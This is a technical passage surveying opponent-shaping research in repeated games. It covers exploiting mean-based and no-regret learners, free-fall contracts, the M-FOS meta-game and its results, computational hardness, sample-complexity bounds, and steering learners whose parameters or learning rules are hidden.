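A plan is a list of pairs $(\alpha_i, t_i)$, meaning that the shaper plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a fraction $t_i$ of the game. Each step moves the point in a straight line:

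$$P_i = P_{i-1} + t_i\,\big(u_L(\alpha_i,b_1),\dots,u_L(\alpha_i,b_N)\big)$$

If a step would cross a boundary between regions, the plan splits it in two at the boundary, so that the learner plays a single action $b_{j_i}$ throughout each step. The shaper's average payoff is then

$$U = \sum_i t_i\, u_O(\alpha_i, b_{j_i})$$

where $u_O$ is the shaper's payoff. The schedule above goes from the origin to (0.05, −0.5, 0), then to (0, −0.45, 0), and ends at (−0.45, 0, 0). Only the last step pays, and it gives $0.45 \times 2 = 0.9$.

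In these coordinates, the same scores give different points on the path when the horizon changes. The scores (30, −300, 0) become (0.03, −0.3, 0) in a game of 1,000 rounds and (0.05, −0.5, 0) in a game of 600.

In a long enough game, a shaper can use a plan fixed in advance to get arbitrarily close to the best value of $U$ against any mean-based learner. No such plan can guarantee more against all mean-based learners. The plan doesn't need to react to the learner's moves, because the shaper's own moves determine the scores.

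Several facts simplify the search. Only differences between scores matter, so one coordinate is redundant. The shaper can merge consecutive steps within a region into one step in which it plays their average. Doubling every $t_i$ gives the same average payoff, so a path can have any length as long as the shaper divides the total payoff by that length. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan is either a path of at most $N$ steps from the origin or a cycle of at most $N$ steps that returns to its starting point or to a larger multiple of it. They left open both the conjecture and how to compute the best plan in general.

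### When changing play can beat commitment

A shaper can get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against every move of the shaper.

The fair-coin commitment in the game above leaves the learner indifferent between Mid and Right. If the shaper lowers the probability of Bottom to 0.49, Right becomes better than Mid by 0.02 per round. Every round of Mid then adds at least 0.02 to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can play Mid in only a vanishing share of rounds. The shaper averages about −0.04, and a smaller change in the probability would bring this closer to 0. This would not work if the learner had a fourth action that always gave it the same payoff as Right but gave the shaper −2. The assumption excludes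 such cases, because no change in the shaper's probabilities could make the learner prefer Right to its copy.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the Stackelberg value is sometimes a ceiling. In the long run, the shaper can't average more if the learner has no swap regret, if a no-regret learner has only two actions, or if the game is constant-sum and the learner has no regret. (Matching pennies, another game on which researchers have tested trained shapers, is constant-sum.)

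The proof for no-swap-regret learners groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\alpha$ be the shaper's average play in the rounds where the learner played Right. If Right were clearly not a best reply to $\alpha$, the learner could have gained by playing a better action in all of those rounds. A no-swap-regret learner can miss such a gain only in a group that makes up a vanishing share of all rounds. In every other group, the learner is playing a best reply to the shaper's average play, so by definition the shaper earns at most the Stackelberg value. In the worked example, the shaper plays only Bottom in the 450 rounds of Right. The best reply to Bottom is Mid, so a no-swap-regret learner would not have kept playing Right.

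With two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret. The learner can switch to always playing the first action, switch to always playing the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those gains grows in proportion to $T$, the gain from the exchange can't either.

The two-action ceiling doesn't apply to the trained shapers in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the learner there also has two moves. The learners that Lu and colleagues trained against update on the payoff of an entire episode, which includes the effects of the shaper's responses. A no-regret learner that chose single moves would defect nearly always and hold the shaper to −2, because regret is calculated with the shaper's moves held fixed, which leaves out the possibility that cooperation now will bring cooperation later.

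*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary to hold a shaper to the Stackelberg value in every game. If a learning algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value over the whole run. Mansour and colleagues contrast a "static fixed strategy" with a "dynamic strategy", and swap regret measures how exposed a learner is to the dynamic kind. A learner is harder to protect when it has private information that changes from round to round. Even if it runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible piece of information, a shaper can still gain a fixed amount per round in some games.

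### Contracts that stop paying

Teaching followed by exploitation also appears in an economic setting. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies an employer, the principal, who pays a worker, the agent, a share $\alpha$ of the value of each success. The principal sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the agent works. In the paper's example, a success is worth 1 and the agent has three levels of effort.

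| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent is willing to make a moderate effort once $\alpha$ reaches 1/3, and a full effort once it reaches 2/3. A principal who offers the same contract in every round can earn at most 1/3 per round. The principal can earn this by setting $\alpha = 1/3$ and keeping two thirds of the payoff from a success that happens half the time, or by setting $\alpha = 2/3$ and keeping one third of the payoff from a certain success.

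Now the agent is a mean-based learner, and the game lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then pays nothing. In the first half, the agent makes a full effort and the principal earns about 200. Full and moderate effort then both have a score of about 100, because each would have earned the agent about 1/6 per round. Once the pay stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses only 1/6, so the agent switches to moderate effort. The score for moderate effort takes another 600 rounds to fall to zero, and until then the agent works unpaid and succeeds half the time. The principal earns 300 in the second half and about 500 in total, compared with 400 under the best fixed contract, while the agent's total payoff is about 0.

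Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a plan of this form, which they call a free-fall contract, is the best possible whenever the principal pays a fixed share of the value produced. Finding the best share and the best switching point is also computationally easy. Against the worst-case mean-based agent, a principal who reacts to the agent's past actions can't do better in the long run than one who fixes the whole sequence at the start. (When the agent learns only from the actions it actually takes, their proof covers only principals who don't randomise.)

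Both sides can gain from this kind of shaping. In some of Guruganesh and colleagues' settings, the best fixed contract induces very little effort, because inducing more would reduce the principal's profit. A principal who plans to stop paying later can pay generously at first, which gets the agent working productively. The agent's average payoff over the whole run equals what he would have earned under the average contract, and in these cases that is more than he would have earned under the best fixed contract. If the agent had used a no-swap-regret algorithm, the principal could have done no better than the best fixed contract, and the agent would have earned less. The learner does worse in auctions, where a seller who knows that a buyer is mean-based can take the entire surplus.

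The principal's advantage depends on knowing when the relationship will end. Suppose she knows only that it will last between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds (this $\gamma$ measures her uncertainty about the ending). Whatever percentage advantage she wants over the best fixed contract, no plan can guarantee it at every possible ending if $\gamma$ is large enough. For any given $\gamma$, she can still guarantee some advantage, but it may be tiny. The worked game shows why. A shaper that plans for 1,000 rounds has earned only 100 if play stops at round 600, and one that plans for 600 ends with only 540 if play continues to 1,000.

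### Finding the best sequence

The previous section's theorem implies that if the scores and the remaining time are a sufficient state, the shaper loses nothing by using a stationary policy on them. Computing that policy can be hard, however. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that for games in general, no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal sequence against Hedge unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game. Efficient algorithms fall short of the optimum by a constant amount per round, even against learners that change very slowly.

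Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this to every deterministic mean-based learner whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. They also show that the problem remains just as hard when the shaper can play mixed strategies but is compared only with the best sequence of pure actions.

Their proof builds a game out of a network of points, some of them joined by lines. For each point, the shaper has an action that activates it and an action that harvests it. Activating a point raises the score of a matching learner action. Harvesting gives the shaper a payoff of 1 in each round that the learner plays that action, but also lowers the action's score until the learner stops playing it. At each point, the shaper can therefore teach the learner an action and then exploit it. The learner also has "alarm" actions, which give the shaper nothing and get the highest score when the shaper has activated two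 joined points. To maximize its payoff, the shaper must therefore find a large set of points with no lines between them, and even approximating the largest such set is a well-known hard problem.

This worst-case result concerns specially built games that grow with the number of rounds. It doesn't make the three-action game above hard, and the contract problem has an efficient solution. Zero-sum games are also easy if the shaper can efficiently compute the learner's responses. In these games, the shaper can play a best reply to the learner's current mixture in every round, without planning ahead or tracking the round number, and fall short of the best possible sequence by at most the learner's regret.

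Brown and colleagues identify another tractable case. They assume that the shaper can move the learner's strategy a short distance in any direction each round, and that the shaper's loss depends, at least approximately, only on the learner's strategy. Their algorithm then does nearly as well as holding the learner at the best single strategy throughout. That is a weaker target than the best sequence of strategies, since teaching and then exploiting relies on moving the learner from one strategy to another.

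All of these results assume that the shaper knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a shaper that doesn't. It describes two games in which the shaper's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever algorithm the shaper uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it earns less than the Stackelberg value, by a constant amount per round, in one of the two games. Such a learner can hide which game it is playing and still keep its regret low.

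The shaper can do better if it knows something about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give methods for a learner that has two actions and always moves in a direction that raises its payoff, and for one that follows a known gradient-based rule with known step sizes. The shaper uses a vanishing share of the rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a single mixed strategy for the rest of the game. It chooses a strategy slightly to the safe side of the estimated tie, so that the learner's best reply is still the intended one if the estimate is a little off. In the long run, this raises the shaper's average payoff to the Stackelberg value.

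## The meta-game: choosing a policy for each episode

In 2022, Lu and colleagues formulated the problem of choosing an inner policy for each episode as a meta-game played over the underlying game. They called their method Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. Researchers have since built other shapers, but the M-FOS formulation remains the standard one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* restated it in 2025 as background for experiments with language models.

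### States, actions and rewards

As before, $\pi_k$ is the shaper's inner policy in episode $k$, $\phi_k$ is the co-player's parameters and $f$ is its learning rule. The meta-state before episode $k$ is the pair of policies from the episode that has just ended:

$$x_k = (\pi_{k-1}, \phi_{k-1})$$

The meta-action is the inner policy for the coming episode. The shaper draws it from its meta-policy $\mu_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$:

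$$\pi_k \sim \mu_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_k)$$

Meanwhile the co-player updates, which gives the transition to the next meta-state:

$$\phi_k = f(\pi_{k-1}, \phi_{k-1}), \qquad x_{k+1} = (\pi_k, \phi_k)$$

The meta-reward $R(\pi_k,\phi_k)$ is what the shaper earns in the episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program calculates it exactly from the two policies, without sampling any moves. The shaper's objective is its expected total over the trial,

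$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} R(\pi_k,\phi_k)\right]$$

where $T$ is 100 in the matrix games.

The shaper's choice of $\pi_k$ affects its own payoff in episode $k$, but affects the co-player's parameters only from $\phi_{k+1}$ onwards. A shaper that defects in episode $k$ therefore gets the full benefit of the learner's current cooperation, and the learner's response lowers the shaper's payoff only from episode $k+1$ onwards.

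The shaper in this meta-game does not have to be selfish. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when the meta-reward is the average payoff of both players, the same method steers every co-player tested into mutual cooperation. The results below are for a shaper that counts only its own payoff.

The shaper may see only part of the meta-state in the general formulation, since a co-player's parameters can be hidden, but it sees the whole meta-state in the matrix games.

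### Training

Training consists of many trials. Each trial starts by giving both players random policies. They play an episode, the co-player updates by its own rule, the meta-policy picks the shaper's next inner policy, and the cycle repeats until the trial ends. The program adjusts $\theta$ only after the trial, to raise the total reward. The next trial starts with a fresh co-player.

Lu and colleagues used two methods to adjust $\theta$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses sampled trials to estimate which way to move the weights, and limits how far they move at once. The genetic algorithm tests a population of 2,048 randomly perturbed networks and carries the best one over to the next generation. Both methods are "model-free", meaning they don't need the formula for $f$ or its derivatives.

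The shaper needs a co-player it can restart thousands of times. It also trains separately against each type of co-player, so its final weights are adapted to one learning rule, even though nobody wrote that rule into the program. Lee and colleagues list the need to retrain for every game as a limitation of the method.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reconstructs the update in the gradient-based version of M-FOS from the public code and identifies a flaw. If a naive learner trains on a batch of $B$ parallel episodes, the reward from the current episode should be scaled by $1/B$ relative to the rewards from later ones. The M-FOS update lacks this factor, so it gives immediate reward too much weight compared with the effects of shaping. This shouldn't matter in the matrix games, where the learner follows an exact gradient instead of sampling a batch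 of episodes.

### A fixed network with changing output

In the prisoner's dilemma, the meta-policy is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and has no internal memory or clock. Since $\theta$ stays the same throughout a trial, the meta-policy is stationary on $x_k$, and the inner policy changes as $x_k$ does.

The shaper loses little by not knowing which episode it is in. If it could earn 0 in the final episode instead of −0.51, the most it can get from a learner that cooperates in every round, its average over 100 episodes would rise by only about 0.005. The PPO runs also discount each later episode by a factor of 0.99, so the last episode counts for about 37% as much as the first, which further weakens the incentive to plan for the end.

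The network has no memory, but one of its inputs is the policy it chose in the previous episode. The shaper can therefore respond differently to two learners with identical parameters, depending on whether the shaper itself has just defected or reciprocated. In principle, it could also count episodes. A player that always defects never reaches the situation in which both players cooperated last round, so its probability of cooperating there has no effect on play. The shaper could raise that probability slightly in every episode and use its value to tell which episode it is in. Lu and colleagues don't report this, but it shows that a rule can depend on time even when the episode number isn't one of its inputs.

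Ordinary learning algorithms are also stationary on this state. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that naive learning and LOLA are meta-policies, because each takes the current pair of policies and returns a slightly altered policy for the next episode. They stop being stationary only if they use something the state leaves out, such as momentum. So M-FOS and LOLA are equally "fixed" in this sense, even though LOLA changes its parameters after every episode.

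Unlike LOLA, M-FOS optimises the whole trial and can replace its entire inner policy between episodes. Cooijmans and colleagues object that this is no longer learning in the usual sense. In their view, M-FOS learns to act with an awareness of others' learning, and it derails naive and LOLA learners by changing policy arbitrarily fast. Their own method, MeVa, estimates the long-run value of each pair of policies and takes small steps to increase it. They report that MeVa also extorts co-players in the prisoner's dilemma and exploits their learning in matching pennies, so a shaper can do both without abrupt policy changes. Speed probably still accounts for part of M-FOS's advantage.

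### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

M-FOS's pattern of teaching with tit-for-tat and then alternating between extortion and defection makes the naive learner's policy oscillate.

The average payoffs show how much each player cooperated. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so if the shaper cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds and the co-player in a share $y$, their payoffs are

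$$u_{\text{shaper}} = -2 - x + 2y, \qquad u_{\text{co-player}} = -2 - y + 2x$$

With both payoffs known, we can solve for $x$ and $y$. The table shows the solutions for the published averages, with rounds weighted by the discount factor. Lu and colleagues devised M-MAML as a comparison method. It learns only a good starting policy and then updates like a naive learner.

| Shaper | Co-player | Shaper's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Shaper cooperates | Co-player cooperates |
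|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS with PPO | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS with genetic algorithm | Naive | −0.745 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| M-FOS with PPO | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 | 98% | 97% |
| M-FOS with genetic algorithm | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS with PPO | M-MAML | −0.84 | −1.52 | 71% | 93% |
| M-FOS with genetic algorithm | M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | 54% | 93% |

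Both versions of M-FOS got the naive learner to cooperate about 95% of the time. The PPO version earned more because it cooperated less in return. LOLA induced much less cooperation from the learner.

The main results in the paper use whichever optimiser did better in each pairing, and the appendix gives results for both. The two most striking claims each hold for only one optimiser. The naive learner falls below −2 only against the PPO version, and LOLA does so only against the genetic algorithm. The PPO version didn't exploit LOLA, and the two settled into almost complete cooperation. The theorem shows that a good stationary policy exists, but a training run may not find it. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, but their tables give only averages, so it's hard to judge how much the results varied between runs.

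### Why a score below −2 matters

A player who always defects gets at least −2 in every round, whatever the other player does. A best response to a fixed policy must therefore earn at least −2, so no fixed policy could push a co-player that always best-responds down to −2.14. The naive learner scored this low because it takes only one gradient step per episode, so it keeps cooperating for a while after the shaper switches to defection. The gradients are exact, so this lag comes from the limited step size rather than noisy estimates.

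The learner's cooperation rate shows that the shaper taught it something, which its score alone doesn't prove. A shaper that always defected would also hold the learner's score below −2 as long as the learner sometimes cooperated. But the learner starts out cooperating about half the time on average, and constant defection can only lower that rate. It could not have cooperated in 95% of rounds over the whole trial unless the shaper had first taught it to cooperate and then kept restoring the habit.

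Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS on a co-player without this lag. Their look-ahead best-responder sees the shaper's next policy before the episode begins and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its reply. M-FOS still earned −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion, which enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs that favours the extorter. The policy defects after the co-player defects and usually cooperates after it cooperates. If the best-responder cooperated throughout, the payoff of −0.71 would mean that the shaper cooperated in 71% of rounds and left the best-responder with −1.58, which is still better than the −2 it would get from mutual defection.

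If this co-player always finds the best response within the thousand steps, its behaviour depends only on the shaper's current policy. The meta-state then contains nothing useful, and the shaper can do no better than play its single best inner policy in every episode. The experiment therefore tests a fixed commitment, even though the shaper was free to change its policy between episodes.

No commitment can earn the shaper more than −0.5 here. The best-responding co-player must get at least −2, so $2x \geq y$, which means the shaper has to cooperate at least half as often as the co-player does. The shaper's payoff is then at most $-2 + 1.5y$, which can't exceed −0.5 because $y$ is at most 1.

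M-FOS scored almost exactly that, −0.51, against the naive learner. Its score is therefore weak evidence that changing play scores higher than commitment. The learner's score of −2.14 is stronger evidence that M-FOS was exploiting a lag. A direct test would compare M-FOS with the best fixed inner policy against the same naive learner, but Lu and colleagues didn't run one.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies gives clearer evidence that changing play can raise a player's reward. Each player chooses heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The other player can guarantee itself an average of 0 by choosing at random, so no commitment can earn more than 0 against a best-responder. In the repeated version, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner when trained with PPO and 0.13 when trained with the genetic algorithm. LOLA earned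 only 0.02, because its play gradually approached the equilibrium, where neither side gains.

A simplified learner shows how such a profit is possible. Suppose the learner's only parameter is $p$, its probability of choosing heads, and it wants the choices to differ. If the shaper plays heads, the learner's payoff is $1-2p$, so each update lowers $p$ by $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the shaper plays tails, each update raises $p$ by the same amount. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shaper can repeat a cycle of two episodes:

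| $p$ | Shaper plays | Shaper earns per round | Next $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Heads | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | Tails | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the first episode, the shaper earns nothing but pushes the learner towards tails. In the second, it exploits the tendency it has created. It earns 0.2 per round on average, by following a stationary rule: play heads when $p$ is 0.5 and tails when it is 0.3. (The match with M-FOS's 0.20 is a coincidence, since the learner in the experiment has five parameters on a different scale.)

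With step size $\alpha$, the cycle earns $2\alpha$ per round, so a learner that takes smaller steps loses less. This is consistent with the earlier result that a shaper can't beat the Stackelberg value of a constant-sum game against a no-regret learner, because this learner is not a no-regret learner. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it loses 0.2 per round when it could have had 0 by always choosing at random, so its regret is at least 0.2 per round.

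### Chicken and the starting state

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −100.

M-FOS did well here against naive learners, earning 0.97 to their −1.03, but LOLA beat it 0.87 to −0.94. After a single update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability, and it appears to keep doing so whatever the other driver does. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 each, which means they collided in about 86% of rounds.

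M-FOS starts each trial with a random policy. LOLA's first update responds to that policy, so by the time M-FOS plays the first policy it has chosen, LOLA is already going straight. M-FOS can then do little better than swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. The two payoffs cancel out in every outcome except a collision, so their total of −1.0 implies roughly one collision per 200 rounds. M-MAML, which can choose only its starting policy, earned −0.42.

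The results so far concern the choice of a rule for moving through the meta-state, but in Chicken the trial's starting state matters more. The theorem about stationary policies guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, but some starting states are much worse than others. A shaper that arrives after its co-player has adopted a threat can lose to a much simpler method that acted first.

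### The cost of a larger state

Making the learner part of the state greatly increases the number of situations a shaper has to learn about. Suppose we round each player's five probabilities to one of ten values. There are then $10^{10}$ meta-states and $10^5$ meta-actions, so a table with one entry for each combination would need $10^{15}$ entries. If the inner policies distinguished one more situation, there would be 100 times as many meta-states.

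Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived a bound on how much experience a shaper needs in a meta-game. Their algorithm, R-FOS, replaces the continuous meta-game with a grid and learns the value of each meta-action in each meta-state separately. Until it has tried a combination a set number of times, it treats that combination as if it gave the maximum possible reward, which leads it to explore widely.

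With high probability, the policy that R-FOS follows is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the grid version of the meta-game, except during a number of steps that grows no faster than

$$\frac{|\hat S|^2\,|\hat A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor between episodes, and $|\hat S|$ and $|\hat A|$ are the numbers of meta-states and meta-actions. If the meta-state consists of the players' policies, these numbers satisfy

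$$|\hat S| \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{\lambda}+1\right)^{n|S||A|}, \qquad |\hat A| \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{|S||A|}}{\lambda}+1\right)^{|S||A|}$$

where the inner game has $n$ players, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and $\lambda$ is the spacing of the grid. The bound is therefore exponential in the size of the inner game and in the number of players. It also rises steeply with the shaper's patience. At the discount of 0.99 that Lu and colleagues used, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ is $10^{12}$.

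The grid introduces an error, because the best policy on the grid may not be the best in the original meta-game. A finer grid reduces this error but multiplies the number of states. To bound the error, Fung and colleagues assume that small changes in the players' policies cause only limited changes in rewards and updates. They also assume that the next meta-state is spread over a range of values, with a bounded probability density. The naive learners in M-FOS's matrix games violate this assumption because their next parameters follow exactly from the current ones.

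A second analysis uses the history of play as the meta-state instead of the policies. There are $(|S||A|)^{nh}$ histories, where $h$ is the number of rounds remembered, so the bound grows exponentially with $h$. In a single-round version of matching pennies, with two players and two moves, there are $4^h$ histories. The bound depends on the square of this number, so each extra round of memory multiplies the bound by 16.

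Fung and colleagues tested this prediction. They couldn't run the version with policies as the meta-state, even for single-round matching pennies, because the table was too large to fit in memory. Instead, they ran a simplified form of the history version, in which the shaper remembers only recent moves and chooses heads or tails directly rather than a whole policy. With $h$ equal to 2, 3 and 4, learning converged after roughly $16^3$, $16^4$ and $16^5$ episodes, or about 4,000, 66,000 and a million. This agrees with the predicted factor of 16. The test was small, though, covering three memory lengths with three runs each in a very simple game.

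These figures apply to a method that learns each cell of a table separately. A neural network can apply what it learns about one pair of policies to similar pairs. This is presumably why M-FOS could be trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game far beyond what R-FOS can handle. But even for a network, whole policies soon become impractical as inputs and outputs. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and their policies are neural networks, Lu and colleagues gave the meta-policy a record of recent play instead of the co-player's parameters.

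## When the co-player's parameters are hidden: memory in place of state

In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS the co-player's parameters. Few shapers outside such experiments could have this access. Whoever runs the co-player may keep its parameters private, and a neural network co-player may have too many to use. The shaper then sees only moves and payoffs. A fixed rule can still respond to the co-player's learning, but only if the shaper has a memory of past play.

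### Beliefs as states

Suppose the shaper knows the learning rule $f$ but not the parameters $\phi$. It can keep a belief $\rho$, which gives a probability to each possible value of $\phi$. After a round in state $s$ in which the shaper plays $a$ and the co-player plays $b$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\rho'(\phi') = \frac{\sum_{\phi} \rho(\phi)\,\pi_\phi(b \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[\phi' = f(\phi,s,a,b)]}{\sum_{\phi}\rho(\phi)\,\pi_\phi(b \mid s)}$$

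The co-player's move makes some of its old parameter values more likely than others, and the learning rule then maps each old value to a new one. For example, leaving learning aside, suppose a co-player cooperates with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the shaper starts out thinking the two equally likely. One cooperation raises the shaper's probability for the higher value from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.988.

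The new belief depends only on the old belief, the state and the two moves. The probability of each co-player move, which is the denominator above, depends only on the old belief and the state. So the pair $(s,\rho)$ has the Markov property, and the shaper always knows its current value. This turns a partially observable problem over $(s,\phi)$ into a fully observable one over $(s,\rho)$. A rule such as "defect if the co-player's expected probability of cooperating is above 0.9" is a stationary policy on the new state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that beliefs are sufficient, so the shaper can forget everything else about past play without doing worse.

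Once beliefs are part of the state, a move can be worth making for the information it provides. A shaper that doesn't know the co-player's step size might reciprocate for a few episodes partly to see how fast cooperation rises, then use that rate to decide how long to teach.

Exact beliefs are rarely practical. For a learner with five real-valued parameters, the belief is a function over a five-dimensional space. For a learner with thousands of network weights, no computer could store the belief. The complete history of play contains the same information but gets longer every round.

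### Steering under an unknown learning rule

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study a case in which the learners' policies are visible but their learning rule is not. The party doing the steering is a mediator outside the game, who pays the players extra rewards to bring them to a chosen outcome. The players' next policies depend only on their current policies and on the rewards, including the payments. The mediator has a finite list of possible learning rules, one of which is the true one, and looks for the steering strategy $\psi$ with the highest average score over the list. If the players learn by rule $f$, the expected score of $\psi$ is

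$$J_f(\psi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\pi_{T+1})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c(\pi_1,u_1) + \dots + c(\pi_T,u_T)\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ stands for all the players' policies at step $t$, $u_t$ for the payments, $\eta$ for how well the final policies meet the goal, $c$ for the cost of the payments, and $\beta$ for how much the goal matters relative to the cost.

If the list contains only one rule, the payments need to depend only on the players' current policies (and, strictly, on the number of steps left, since $T$ is finite). If it contains several, the right payments for the same policies may differ from rule to rule. The mediator's only evidence about which rule is true is how the players responded to earlier payments, so its strategy has to depend on history. Huang and colleagues replace the history with a belief that assigns each rule a probability. The state then consists of the players'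 policies and these probabilities.

The mediator gets only one run with the real players and can't reset them. It therefore finds $\psi$ in simulation and keeps it fixed during deployment, when only the belief changes. Huang and colleagues point out that the strategy still acts as an online learning algorithm, because it specifies how to respond to whatever evidence arrives.

The test used the Stag Hunt, where two players earn 5 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both gather, while a lone hunter gets 0 and the gatherer 4. The players' learning rates varied randomly around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mediator can work out a player's learning rate by comparing that player's policy before and after an update. Each observed rate typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true mean by about 1.65, so ten observations would raise even odds to about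 150 to 1. The table shows how often each strategy brought the players within a small distance of the goal, and their average payoff.

| Steering strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

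The strategy designed for fast learners usually fails on slow ones, and the one designed for slow learners pays fast ones more than necessary. The belief-based strategy mostly avoids both problems. A mediator who always assumed slow learners would have succeeded more often than the belief-based strategy, but at an average cost of 9.4 instead of 8.3. So in this test, tracking the learning rule reduced the cost of steering but wasn't necessary for success.

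Beliefs are hard to work with when the list of possibilities is long. Another experiment had ten players, each of one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Some types learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold. All types responded in the same way to payments below the thresholds, so those payments revealed nothing about type. The mediator spent the first 30 of 500 steps making payments chosen to reveal the types, then settled on the most likely combination and steered the players as if that combination were certain. It identified the types almost perfectly within those 30 steps, whereas with random payments it took more than 300.

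### Frozen weights and changing activations

A recurrent neural network can stand in for an explicit belief. Such a network has a memory, a list of numbers $h$ called activations, which it updates after each observation $o$:

$$h_t = g_w(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_w(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The network's weights $w$ determine how its memory $h$ changes and which action it takes given that memory. If the weights are frozen, both functions are fixed, so the network is a stationary policy on a state that includes its own memory. Its behaviour can still change a great deal over a trial because $h$ changes.

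A network with a single activation illustrates this. Let $h$ be a running average of the co-player's cooperation, with $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,c_t$, where $c_t$ is 1 if the co-player has just cooperated and 0 otherwise. The shaper reciprocates while $h$ is below 0.9 and defects while it is above. This is the rule from the first section that switched at a cooperation probability of 0.9, except that it uses $h$ as an estimate of that probability. If $h$ starts at 0.5 and the co-player always cooperates, the shaper switches after 16 rounds.

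The estimate $h$ is noisy. Against a co-player that cooperates 85% of the time, it typically differs from 0.85 by about 0.08, so the shaper will sometimes defect too early. Averaging over more rounds would reduce the noise, but the estimate would then lag further behind changes in the co-player's behaviour.

A trained network has many more activations, and nobody specifies what they should represent. Training selects weights that earn a high total reward over a trial, so the memory needs to preserve only facts about the learner that help the shaper choose its moves. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained shapers with a memory of 16 activations for trials of 1,000 episodes, each 100 rounds long. Those 16 numbers had to summarise up to 100,000 rounds of play with as many as four co-players. The shapers improved the players' total payoff over naive learning by less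 as groups grew from three players to five. The limited memory may not be the reason, since shapers had most trouble in games where cooperating benefits a player only if a majority cooperates.

### From two networks to one

In the Coin Game, red and blue players move around a three-by-three grid. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. M-FOS uses two networks here. The inner network chooses the moves and has a recurrent memory of the current episode. After each episode, the outer network processes a record of it and produces a list of numbers, which the inner network receives as an extra input throughout the next episode. Anything the outer network has inferred about the co-player's learning can reach the inner network only through that list.

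*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merged the two networks into a single recurrent one, called Shaper. Each trial begins with a new co-player and with Shaper's memory empty. Shaper updates its activations after every move. At the end of an episode, the co-player updates its parameters, and Shaper carries its activations into the next episode. The training program adjusts Shaper's weights and clears its memory only after the last episode, because information about one co-player would mislead it about the next. It adjusts the weights by evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes and moves towards those that scored well.

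Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in this memory. Within-episode memory, which they call history, covers the current episode. A shaper needs it to reward or punish recent moves, as tit-for-tat does. Across-episode memory, which they call context, covers the whole trial so far. It shows how the co-player's play has changed from one update to the next, which is evidence about the co-player's learning rate and even its payoffs. Khan and colleagues describe M-FOS's across-episode memory as reaching back only one episode. Shaper keeps both kinds of memory in the same activations, and it outscored M-FOS in most of their games.

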